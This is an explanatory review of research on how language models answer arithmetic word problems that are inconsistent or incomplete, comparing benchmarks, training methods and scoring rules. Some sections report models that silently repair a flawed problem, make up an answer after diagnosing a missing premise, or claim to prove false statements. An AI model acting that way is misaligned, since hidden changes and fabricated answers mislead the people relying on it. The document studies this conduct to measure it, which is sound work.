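# How language models reason about arithmetic word problems with inconsistent numbers

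## Impossible word problems and the models asked to solve them

An arithmetic word problem describes a situation in ordinary language and requires the reader to calculate a number from those in the text. Researchers use large collections of these problems to test language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nearly all the problems have exactly one answer, but a few do not, because of a misprint or because someone altered a number on purpose. Models that write out long working before they answer often write early on that something is wrong with a problem like this. They then continue for thousands of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), trying possible typos and other readings, and often give a number anyway.

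*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* by Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) includes a short example. Zaid earns $6,000. He spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. How much does he have left?

- After the rent: 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000
- After the donation: 2,000 − 1,500 = 500
- After the gift: 500 − 700 = −200

In the solvable version of the problem, Zaid donates one quarter of the rest, which leaves him $1,500 before the gift and $800 after it. Ma and colleagues made the problem impossible by changing one fraction. In their illustration, a model without reasoning training answers that Zaid has −$200 left. A reasoning model alternates between apologies and new attempts for so long that Ma and colleagues cut 14,188 tokens from its reply to fit it on the page.

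If x is the money left, then x = 6,000 × 1/3 × 1/4 − 700, which has exactly one solution, −200. That solution breaks a condition the text never states: money left over cannot be negative, because a man with $500 cannot hand over $700. A reader who lets Zaid borrow can accept −200, so whether this problem is impossible depends partly on the reader. Ma and colleagues also list phrases such as "-20 votes" and "2.5 people", which are harder to accept, since nobody can owe votes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, altered a value or an assumption in mechanics problems so that the result broke physical law, and had two independent solvers confirm that each problem was impossible.

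A problem can also contradict itself openly. Suppose it states that a club has ten members, later states that the club has twenty, and asks how much the club collects if each member pays $5. A reader can find this contradiction by comparing two sentences. To find the flaw in the Zaid problem, a reader must finish the arithmetic and compare the result with what they know about money.

Researchers produce open contradictions in bulk. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a method in which a language model adds conflicting conditions to solvable problems. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, did something similar with tax cases. One case says that Alice and Bob file separately in 2017 and also that they file jointly that year. They avoided conflicting numbers because a reader can take two different figures as an update or an approximation. The same is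 true of the club, which may have grown, so a charitable reader may be able to reconcile even an open contradiction.

### One answer, none or several

The simplest way to sort these problems is to count the answers that satisfy every condition, including the unstated ones about the world. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) formalizes this. Let U be the set of admissible answers and Γ the set of conditions. A task is inconsistent if no member of U satisfies Γ, and underdetermined if at least two members satisfy it and differ in a way that matters. The classification can depend on the choice of U. For example, the Zaid problem has one answer if U contains all real numbers but none if U contains only non-negative numbers.

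| Answers that fit | Kind of problem | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Well posed | Zaid donates a quarter of the rest: $800 |
| None | Inconsistent | Zaid donates three quarters of the rest and cannot go into debt |
| Several | Incomplete | Zaid donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter an unstated sum: anything from $0 to $1,500 |

Incomplete problems, which give too little information rather than conflicting information, have been studied more than inconsistent ones. Papers usually call the flaw a missing premise. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made incomplete problems by deleting a number from sound ones. In one of their source problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. Without the number of sprints, their length or the number of sessions, the total cannot be determined.

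In the best-known incomplete problem, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and pupils are asked for the captain's age. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, describe the original 1980 study, in which 78% of first- and second-graders combined the two numbers and gave the result as an age. Education researchers attribute this to the rules of the classroom, where pupils may see that the answer is senseless and still think the teacher wants a number.

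Flawed problems also occur by accident. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a widely used test set of elementary problems, and found that 9 lacked information or described an impossible situation.

Published labels do not always match the count. Fan and colleagues made one of their sets by attaching one problem's question to another's story, so a passage about Paco's cookies ends with the question of how many pencils "she" has. They call this a logical inconsistency, but the cookie story does not rule out any number of pencils, so by the count the problem is incomplete. Ma and colleagues' collection uses five labels: undefined variables, illogical scenarios, incorrect assumptions, misused units and inconsistent conditions. Problems with undefined variables are incomplete, those with inconsistent conditions are inconsistent, and those with the other three labels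 have to be judged case by case. Of the 682 problems they adapted from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, about 15% have undefined variables and 24% have inconsistent conditions. An average score over the whole collection therefore mixes incomplete and inconsistent problems.

*FlowEdit* (2026) disputes the middle row of the table. It calls a problem with conflicting conditions "multiply solvable" because each consistent subset of the conditions has its own answer. The club collects $50 if we drop the sentence about twenty members and $100 if we drop the sentence about ten. This is a good description of what a helpful reader might do next, but the classification still holds. Neither $50 nor $100 satisfies all the conditions, whereas every candidate answer to an incomplete problem satisfies all the conditions of that problem.

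### Why the definition cannot rest on logical consequence

Fan and colleagues define their problems by counting the answers that follow logically from the premises. They write F(P, Q) for the set of these answers, where P is the premises and Q is the question. A problem has a missing premise if this set contains exactly one answer with the premise included and some other number of answers without it.

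For incomplete problems this works. If the premises allow both $300 and $400, they entail neither, so F is empty. Extending the definition to inconsistent problems gives a strange result, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the standard argument for this to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Applied to the club, it runs as follows:

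1. The club has ten members.
2. So either the club has ten members or it collects $73. (An "or" statement is true if one half is.)
3. The club has twenty members, so it does not have ten.
4. So it collects $73.

The same argument works with any other sum in place of $73. If we count the answers that a problem's conditions entail, the incomplete problem therefore has none, because many answers fit it, and the inconsistent problem has every possible answer, because none fits it. This issue doesn't arise for Fan and colleagues, since deleting a premise from a consistent set cannot create a contradiction. Some logics, called paraconsistent, block the argument, usually by rejecting one of its steps, but counting the answers that satisfy the conditions avoids the issue.

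*Prove What You Can* (2026) reports on a system that translates short texts into formulas and tries to prove or disprove a conclusion. The texts are logic exercises and include no arithmetic word problems. The system revised 378 of its verdicts and got 52 of the revisions wrong. In 41 of those 52, the formulas contradicted each other, which made every conclusion provable. Because the prover tried to prove each conclusion before its negation, it marked all 41 as true.

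Language models do not answer contradictory problems arbitrarily. In the contradictory tax cases of Sadowski and Chudziak, the four models that were most accurate on clean cases mostly gave the answer to the clean case, as if the conflicting sentence were absent. They almost never did this when a needed number was missing, so evidence about incomplete problems may not apply to inconsistent ones.

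### What a reasoning model is

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, until it picks a marker that ends the reply or reaches a length limit. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

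The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule can be as simple as the one in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the program extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

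The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in some detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model of that name is now far from the strongest, but it matters here because both Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues tested it. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

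advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and we count only the reward for accuracy. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

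The only other reward was for putting the working and the answer between the proper tags. No one graded the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Each attempt was limited to 32,768 tokens, a limit DeepSeek later raised to 65,536. R1 itself went through further stages, including more reinforcement learning and training on written examples to make its traces readable.

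Distillation is a cheaper way to get a similar result. Developers collect the outputs of a strong model and train a smaller one to reproduce them. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning samples. When it drew several responses to a reasoning problem, it kept only the correct ones. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, the smaller models learned from these examples without any reinforcement learning of their own. They learned to produce long reasoning traces by imitation. Several of these distilled models were included with R1 in the tests on flawed problems.

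### What a model can do with a flawed problem

A reply to a flawed problem can take five forms. The second column shows what each might look like for Zaid.

| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A number | "Zaid has −$200 left." |
| Silent repair | "Zaid has $800 left", with no mention that the model replaced three quarters by one quarter |
| Flagged repair | "Zaid cannot give away $700 if he has only $500. If the donation was meant to be one quarter, he has $800 left." |
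| Abstention | "The problem cannot be solved as written, because the gift exceeds the money he has." |
| No conclusion | The model is still trying out readings when it reaches the token limit |

A repair is any change to the problem, or new reading of it, that makes it solvable, even if the numbers stay the same. For example, a reply that gives −$200 and explains that Zaid is now in debt repairs the problem by reading "left" as a balance, and the explanation makes that reading clear.

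Replies do not always fall clearly into one type. Strohmaier and colleagues sorted thousands of replies to word problems by hand, and one of their categories, "noticed", covers replies that remark on the flaw but compute an answer anyway. In one of these, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, concludes that Jill has −3 peaches, adds that this is unusual and carries on. The reader gets a warning but no repaired problem. Another category, "addressed", covers replies that adapt the problem or supply an assumption, whether or not they mention the change.

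Some tests cannot show whether a model missed a contradiction or silently resolved it in favour of one sentence. Sadowski and Chudziak, for example, let their models return only a dollar amount or a null value. A model that returns $6,621 for Alice's contradictory tax case, the same figure as for the clean one, could have done either.

Abstention also needs a definition, because a bare refusal is not very informative. Fan and colleagues, who use incomplete problems, count a reply as abstaining if it identifies the missing premise and then either declines to answer or asks for the information. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics that includes both inconsistent and incomplete questions, requires a "diagnostic refusal", in which the reply says that the question has no well-defined answer as written and ideally gives a brief reason. It counts a refusal that does not engage with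 the mathematics as wrong.

A program that only looks for a final number could mistake a response cut off by the token limit for an abstention. When 120 requests produced no complete solution within the first token limit, Strohmaier and colleagues reran them with a higher limit instead of counting them as refusals.

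## Tests that pair each problem with a flawed copy

A model can miss the flaw in a problem because it does not notice it or because it cannot do the mathematics. An early test did not clearly separate these causes. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 alter sound problems from MATH, a standard set of secondary-school problems harder than GSM8K, and kept 363 flawed ones in a collection named FaultyMath. Most of these problems are inconsistent, though some are incomplete. Ten models attempted them without being warned that they might be flawed. The best, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified 33% as flawed, but it also solved only 58.5% of the sound problems in MATH.

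One FaultyMath problem gives the cost of two purchases:

- 8 pounds of feathers and 2 ounces of gold cost $932
- 14 pounds of feathers and 3 ounces of gold cost $932

The task is to find the cost of 5 pounds of feathers and 5 ounces of gold. The second purchase contains more of both goods for the same money, so at least one price must be negative. The two equations give −$233 for a pound of feathers and $1,398 for an ounce of gold, so the total is $5,825. GPT-4-Turbo gave this answer, so it presumably did the algebra correctly without flagging the negative price. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered $1,160 and Qwen-1.5-72B answered $3,883.33, so both missed the flaw and also got the algebra wrong.

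In a paired test, researchers give the model both the flawed problem and the sound one it came from, as separate questions. The two versions share a story, most of their wording and nearly all their arithmetic, so a difference between the replies probably comes from the flaw and not from the length or topic of the problem. The sound version also shows whether a model calls every problem flawed. Pairing does not control for memorization, however. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that saw the original problem in training may give the original answer even when a number has changed.

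### Deleting a number

Fan and colleagues studied incomplete problems only. They took GSM8K questions with two or three numbers, deleted one number at random and had people discard any question that was still solvable. This left 582 pairs. Here are the results for six of their models, the first two without reasoning training:

| Model | Tokens on sound problems | Tokens on incomplete problems | Abstention on incomplete problems |
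| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

When a number was missing, the four reasoning models produced 2.4 to 4.4 times as much text as they did on the sound problems, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 produced slightly less. On the incomplete problems, DeepSeek-R1 produced 16 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and abstained about a third as often. None of the six models abstained on more than 1.4% of the sound problems, so the abstentions were selective.

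OpenAI's o1 is an exception. It also wrote much more when a number was missing, but it abstained slightly more often than any of the models without reasoning training, so longer working doesn't always come with less abstention. GPT-4o, at 46.9%, still failed to abstain on more than half of the incomplete problems.

Abstention rates varied widely with how Fan and colleagues made the problems. When they attached a question to the wrong story, as with Paco's cookies and the pencils, R1 abstained 84.3% of the time and GPT-4o 96.3%. When they asked for the value of a formula with undefined letters, such as ln(a + b), R1 abstained 6% of the time and GPT-4o 70%. On competition-level problems from MATH with a premise removed, R1 abstained 3.8% of the time and GPT-4o 15.4%. GPT-4o abstained more often than R1 on all three kinds of incomplete problem, but each model's rate varied so much between kinds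 that a single abstention rate for incomplete problems is not very informative.

Another weakness of comparing R1 with GPT-4o is that different companies trained them on different data. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison. It compares each of six reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with an instruction-tuned version, meaning one trained to follow requests but not to write long reasoning traces. Half the test questions came from GSM8K, some of them with one needed value removed. The other half came from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets that includes incomplete problems, false premises and questions with no known answer. The prompt told every model that information might be missing, and to abstain and stop early if it was.

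Even with that instruction, the reasoning models abstained correctly less often than they answered correctly. The instruction-tuned versions abstained correctly more often than they answered correctly, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the gap. That is plausible, but a developer's two versions of a model can also differ in other ways. *AbstentionBench* had reported a similar result, which Sadowski and Chudziak summarize as a 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training.

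Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, analysing data from 83 participants who first saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions and then judged six questions each. They spotted missing information well above chance, though on mathematics they judged the answerable questions more accurately. They took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, and may have been slightly quicker on the unanswerable mathematics questions. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer.

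### Five kinds of flaw

Ma and colleagues' collection focuses mostly on inconsistent problems. The 2024 version had 150 pairs, all from GSM8K, and the 2026 version has 1,129 flawed problems from four sources. For the 2026 version, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote sound problems using handwritten rules for the five kinds of flaw and explained why each result was unreasonable. A program then discarded rewrites whose wording differed too much from the original. Finally, people checked the rest and rejected or revised any that had no real flaw or an overly obvious one.

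Their breakdown of the five kinds is easy to misread. The row labelled "Total" is a plain average of the four sources, so the 19 problems from AIME, an American school competition, count for as much as the 682 from GSM8K. Weighting by the number of problems gives a different picture:

| Kind of flaw | "Total" row | Weighted by count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect assumptions | 38.4% | 39% |
| Inconsistent conditions | 40.9% | 29% |
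| Misused units | 8.5% | 15% |
| Undefined variables | 8.1% | 12% |
| Illogical scenarios | 4.0% | 6% |

Incorrect assumptions and inconsistent conditions therefore make up about two thirds of the collection, not four fifths. Undefined variables, the only flaw that clearly leaves a problem incomplete, make up about an eighth.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, marked the replies. A reply earned 1 if it identified the main flaw, explained it coherently and proposed a valid fix, 0.5 if it detected the flaw partly or explained it vaguely, and 0 if it missed the flaw. Ma and colleagues averaged these marks over all the flawed problems. They calculated a second score using only the flawed copies of problems that the tested model could solve in their sound form.

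| Model | Accuracy on sound problems | Score on flawed problems | Score where it solved the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 0.942 | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.959 | 0.815 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.607 | 0.624 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.919 | 0.605 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.935 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.894 | 0.267 | 0.276 |

Grok-3-Reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models. A model can be much better at solving problems than at checking them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, solved 89% of the sound problems but scored only 0.267 on the flawed ones.

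Because these scores include partial credit, they are not percentages of flaws detected. GPT-4o's 0.607 could come from full marks on 61% of the problems and none on the rest, or from full marks on 21% and half marks on the others.

The most informative comparison is between R1 and V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. R1 scored 0.815 and V3 scored 0.594, but R1 may have had some advantage because it generated the flaws it was later tested on. QwQ-32B-Preview did no better than GPT-4o, so a long reasoning trace did not guarantee a high score.

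### Why the two studies disagree

DeepSeek-R1 does far worse than GPT-4o in Fan and colleagues' study but far better in Ma and colleagues' study. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

An obvious possible explanation for the different results is the kind of flaw. All of the problems in Fan and colleagues' study are incomplete, compared with about 15% of the GSM8K problems in Ma and colleagues' collection. R1 scored 0.830 on all of those GSM8K problems together. It could have scored zero on every incomplete problem, those with an undefined variable, and still reached 0.852. To score 0.830 that way, it would have needed nearly full marks on everything else, which is unlikely. Still, we can learn very little from Ma and colleagues' average about how R1 handles incomplete problems, so the two results can both be right.

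A better test would make both kinds of flawed copy from the same sound problem. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VC Search*, did this for four sets of elementary word problems, including GSM8K and SVAMP. For the incomplete copy, a language model replaced a number with indefinite words. For the inconsistent copy, it added a condition that conflicts with the others. The resulting benchmark, PMC, has more than 5,000 flawed problems. They built it to test a method that hands problems to a constraint solver, but they also tested four small models without reasoning training, all designed for programming. Each model knew from the prompt that some problems might be flawed. These are the percentages of flawed problems the models rejected, with a basic prompt and with a prompt to work step by step:

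| Model | Inconsistent, basic | Incomplete, basic | Inconsistent, step by step | Incomplete, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9 | 75.2 | 37.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.9 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.0 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 10.6 | 3.8 | 24.0 | 40.8 |

When they worked step by step, all four models rejected inconsistent problems less often than incomplete ones. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, rejected 37.9% of the inconsistent problems and 72.3% of the incomplete ones. With the basic prompt, the two models that rejected the fewest incomplete problems rejected inconsistent ones more often. Sadowski and Chudziak found a similar weakness in tax cases, which are not arithmetic word problems. The more accurate models answered 63–76% of the contradictory cases as if they had no contradictions.

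So contradictions seem to be the harder kind of flaw for models that do not reason at length. If reasoning training helps with contradictions but hurts with missing numbers, that would explain the reversal. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) offers some support for the idea that reasoning training helps with contradictions. It tests sixteen open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, on synthetic logic puzzles with no arithmetic. Each puzzle contains a chain of five rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), the fact that A holds, and a denial of a link in the middle. The model must say whether the last link is True, False or Indeterminate, and only Indeterminate counts as correct.

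The seven instruction-tuned models scored between 0% and 0.3%, and the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Most of the sixteen followed consistent chains of up to 128 rules almost perfectly, so chain length was not the obstacle. The position of the contradiction affected scores, but in different directions for different models. One R1 distillation scored 90% when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first.

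This comparison favours the reasoning models in two ways. The prompt never says that "Indeterminate" is the right answer when premises conflict, and in classical logic "True" also follows from such premises. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer may therefore reflect how it interpreted the labels. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to replies of at most 128 tokens, which left little room to work out that the middle link must be true before comparing it with the denial.

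A strict length limit can make a reasoning model look unable to find a flaw that it would have reported later. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) included 25 unpaired mathematics prompts with an invalid claim or an impossible result, such as a fraction of a person. GPT-4o recognized the flaw in 16% of them, while R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored zero. These scores count only flaws recognized within 1,000 tokens, and R1 averaged more than that on sound GSM8K problems in Fan and colleagues' study. When Bamgbose and colleagues added instructions about the expected behaviour, R1 rose to 76% and GPT-4o to 68%, but the other two reasoning models stayed at 4% or below.

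#### Flaws that appear only during the calculation

Perhaps reasoning models did well in Ma and colleagues' study because many of the flaws appear only when someone does the arithmetic. In the Zaid problem, the flaw shows up once $500 has to cover a $700 gift. A missing number, by contrast, prevents the calculation, and a model can report it without doing any arithmetic.

Ma and colleagues' second score counts only problems whose sound version the model could solve. It was meant to correct for models that never get far enough to reach the flaw, but it hardly changes the results. R1 moves from 0.815 to 0.824 and GPT-4o from 0.607 to 0.624, so the gap between them stays at about 0.2. Inability to do the mathematics therefore doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score. This test is limited, though. GPT-4o solved 95.5% of the sound GSM8K problems, so the correction removed few of them. A model that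 can solve the original may also fail to check whether an intermediate result is possible in the real world, as GPT-4-Turbo apparently did with the price of feathers.

If contradictions surface during the calculation, a prompt to work step by step should help more with inconsistent problems than with incomplete ones. In the PMC results, this was true only of Qwen2.5 7B, whose rejection rate rose by 12 points on inconsistent problems and fell by 3 on incomplete ones. The other three models gained much more on incomplete problems. The idea may still be right for particular problems like Zaid's, but it does not explain these averages.

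#### The scoring rule

The two studies also score replies differently. Suppose a model writes that a number is missing, states an assumed value and calculates an answer. Fan and colleagues would not count this reply as abstention, because it neither declines to answer nor asks for the number. Ma and colleagues give full marks only to replies that propose a valid fix.

This could reverse the order of R1 and GPT-4o only if R1 writes such replies more often. Some reasoning models do seem to diagnose a flaw and answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly diagnosed a missing premise in its reasoning trace, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Such a reply can earn credit from Ma and colleagues only if it includes the diagnosis.

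The scoring rule is unlikely to explain everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues told their judge to count hedging and requests for clarification as abstention, a looser standard than Fan and colleagues', and the reasoning models still did worse than their instruction-tuned versions. Of the three explanations, the kind of flaw has the most support, although some of the evidence comes from logic puzzles. To settle the matter, someone could run R1, V3 and GPT-4o on both halves of PMC and mark the same replies under both rules.

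### What counts as a good reply

The scoring rules reflect a disagreement about what a model should do. Fan and colleagues think an ideal system notices the gap and stops. Ma and colleagues want the model to diagnose the flaw and repair it. *Soohak* requires only the diagnosis. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, use a scale with more steps for BrokenArXiv, a test that gives models false statements to prove. The test is part of MathArena, their platform for testing models on new research mathematics. A model gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for silently changing the statement, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or could not prove it, and 3 for saying that the statement is false.

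Applied to the Zaid problem, the rules would give roughly these marks:

| Reply | Fan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | *Soohak* | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "−$200" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| "$800", without mentioning the change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Flaw explained, then $800 for a donation of one quarter | 0 | 1 | 0 | probably 1 | 3 of 3 |
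| Flaw explained, no answer | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| "I cannot solve this" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

The rules differ most in the third row. The case for stopping is strongest when the problem is incomplete. If the text does not say how much Zaid gave his daughter, any figure the model supplies is arbitrary. An inconsistent problem often has only a few plausible repairs, and a teacher who mistyped a fraction would probably find it useful to see the likely intended problem along with its answer. The repair does the reader little harm as long as the reply states it. If the repair is silent, the reader can't tell the reply from an ordinary correct answer. Dekoninck and colleagues give a silent repair one point, which seems generous, at least for a word problem.

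The last row raises another difficulty, because "I cannot solve this" might mean that the problem is impossible or that it is too hard. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* therefore trains models to use one label for unsolvable problems and another for problems beyond their capacity. Tian and colleagues score solving and rejecting together, giving a full point for rejecting a flawed problem or solving a sound one, and half a point for rejecting a sound one. With equal numbers of sound and flawed problems, a program that rejects everything would score 75%. A model that only admits failure would get 66.7% on BrokenArXiv, so scores on these tests are informative only above those levels.

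Some researchers grade the reasoning trace instead of the reply. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) has a judge decide which verdict dominates the trace, because models often change their assessment partway through. If a trace mentions the flaw but mostly solves a repaired version of the problem, the judge may decide that the model treated the problem as solvable, even if the final reply explains the flaw correctly.

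Whatever the rule, the score depends partly on whether the prompt makes refusal an option. When Rahman and colleagues hinted that a problem could be flawed, Gemini 1.5 Pro's detection rate rose from 33% to 96%. With a false hint that the problem was valid, the rate was 34%, about the same as with no hint, so Gemini seems to have been treating the problems as valid by default.

*ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models permission to call a problem unsolvable is not always enough. Its dataset has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, some incomplete and some inconsistent, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). The problems range from high-school to olympiad level, so most are harder than arithmetic word problems. When the prompt told models to say if a problem was unsolvable, larger models improved markedly on the unsolvable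 problems and stayed reliable on the solvable ones, but small models rarely made any progress.

### When models write the flaws and mark the replies

Most of these collections are large because a language model wrote the flaws, but a model's label of "unsolvable" is not very reliable. Rahman and colleagues started with 2,000 rewrites by GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted each problem, was given an explanation of why it was supposedly unsolvable, and produced a verdict. This left 635 problems for which the verdict was that the problem was flawed and that GPT-4's first attempt had missed the flaw. Human checkers found that 272 of these (43%) could be solved.

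The selection probably explains part of this, since GPT-4 may have solved some problems without noticing a flaw because they had none. The selection also made FaultyMath unusually hard for GPT-4, which identified 31% of the final set as flawed. That figure probably understates how often it would catch flaws in general.

Missing numbers are easier to verify. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), a study of incomplete problems, three doctoral students checked 128 problems that DeepSeek-R1 had already approved and disagreed with R1 on only 5. But the students could see R1's verdict and the stated reason each problem was incomplete, which may have made them more likely to agree. PMC relies entirely on models for this step. Two models look for a valid solution, and a problem goes back for rewriting if either finds one, but it stays in if both wrongly consider it unsolvable.

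The supposedly sound problem in a pair can also be flawed. *RePro* (2026), a paper on machine rewriting of benchmark problems, warns that a rewrite meant to be solvable may lose a condition, gain conflicting ones or come with a wrong reference answer. If this happens to the sound copy, comparing a model's results on the two versions no longer isolates the effect of the deliberate flaw.

Marking brings its own errors. Two reviewers with doctoral-level training read GPT-4-Turbo's replies to FaultyMath and decided that it had identified 63 of the 363 flaws, or 17.4%. Model judges read the same replies and arrived at very different rates:

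| Judge | Flaws identified by GPT-4-Turbo |
| --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 17.4% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 19.8% |
| GPT-4, with an explanation of the flaw | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o, three different prompts | 3.6% to 5.0% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human reviewers on 84–86% of the replies, only slightly more than the 83% a judge would have reached by always answering "missed". Fan and colleagues also used GPT-4o as their judge. The same bias may not apply there, because their problems are simpler and a missing number is easier to describe. If it did apply, their abstention rates would be too low.

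*DNR Bench* has a similar weakness. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels 85% of the time, but the correlation between the two was only 0.455 because nearly all the labels were "yes". Dekoninck and colleagues report better agreement for BrokenArXiv. Their judge matched a human on 95 of 100 replies, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. Their judge also has an easier task. Since every statement in the test is false, it only needs to classify what the model did and doesn't have to check any mathematics.

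### Results for newer models

GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are now far behind the best systems. The two closest tests of newer systems use research mathematics instead of arithmetic word problems, and neither pairs its flawed items with sound copies.

The 99 refusal questions in *Soohak* do have one advantage over machine-made flaws, which is that people made the mistakes. The organizers paid mathematicians and students for original problems and kept some submissions that reviewers had rejected as inconsistent or incomplete. No model correctly diagnosed half of them on average:

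| Model | Refusal questions diagnosed, average of three attempts |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 2.7% |

More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B solve problems but did not improve its results on the refusal questions. When the organizers raised its reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of hard solvable problems it got right at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%. On the refusal questions, the same measure fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. With a token limit five times as large, the two figures were 29.7% and 55.6%. There were only 99 refusal questions, so the fall may be partly chance.

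BrokenArXiv covers models from the autumn of 2026. Since August, its false statements have been conjectures or predictions that a recent paper refuted, so these errors also come from people. The statements are false claims, not problems with conflicting numbers, but they resemble inconsistent problems in one respect: no correct response can do what the prompt asks. These are the October scores:

| Model | BrokenArXiv, October 2026 |
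| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored above 66.7%, the score a model would get by always admitting failure. Gemini 4 Argon scored lowest of the five, although it came second on the same platform's solvable research questions that month.

The best models have nearly stopped making false claims on this test. Dekoninck and colleagues examined 168 replies by GPT-6 Astra to the August statements and found none that claimed to prove a false statement. Astra said that the statement was false in 77 replies. In the other 91, more than half, it said that it could not prove the statement, which avoided the error but did not identify the flaw.

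## What models write while they look for a reading that works

A contradiction shows that something in a problem is wrong, but not which part. In the Zaid problem, the amount left over is

salary × (1 − rent share) × (1 − donated share) − gift

and it must not be negative. A change to any one of the four numbers can repair the problem:

| Number changed | In the text | Values that make the problem possible |
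| --- | --- | --- |
| Gift | $700 | at most $500 |
| Donated share | 3/4 | at most 65% |
| Rent share | 2/3 | at most 8/15, or about 53% |
| Salary | $6,000 | at least $8,400 |

Each row allows a range of values, so even a reader who knew which number was wrong would have to guess the right one. If 3/4 should be 1/4, Zaid has $800 left. If the rent takes one third of his salary instead of two thirds, he has $300, and if the gift has an extra zero, he has $430. Other readings keep the numbers as they are. If Zaid gives his daughter the $700 before he donates, he donates three quarters of $1,300 and keeps $325. If the $700 is part of the donation, he keeps $500. Swapping the two fractions still gives −$200 because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

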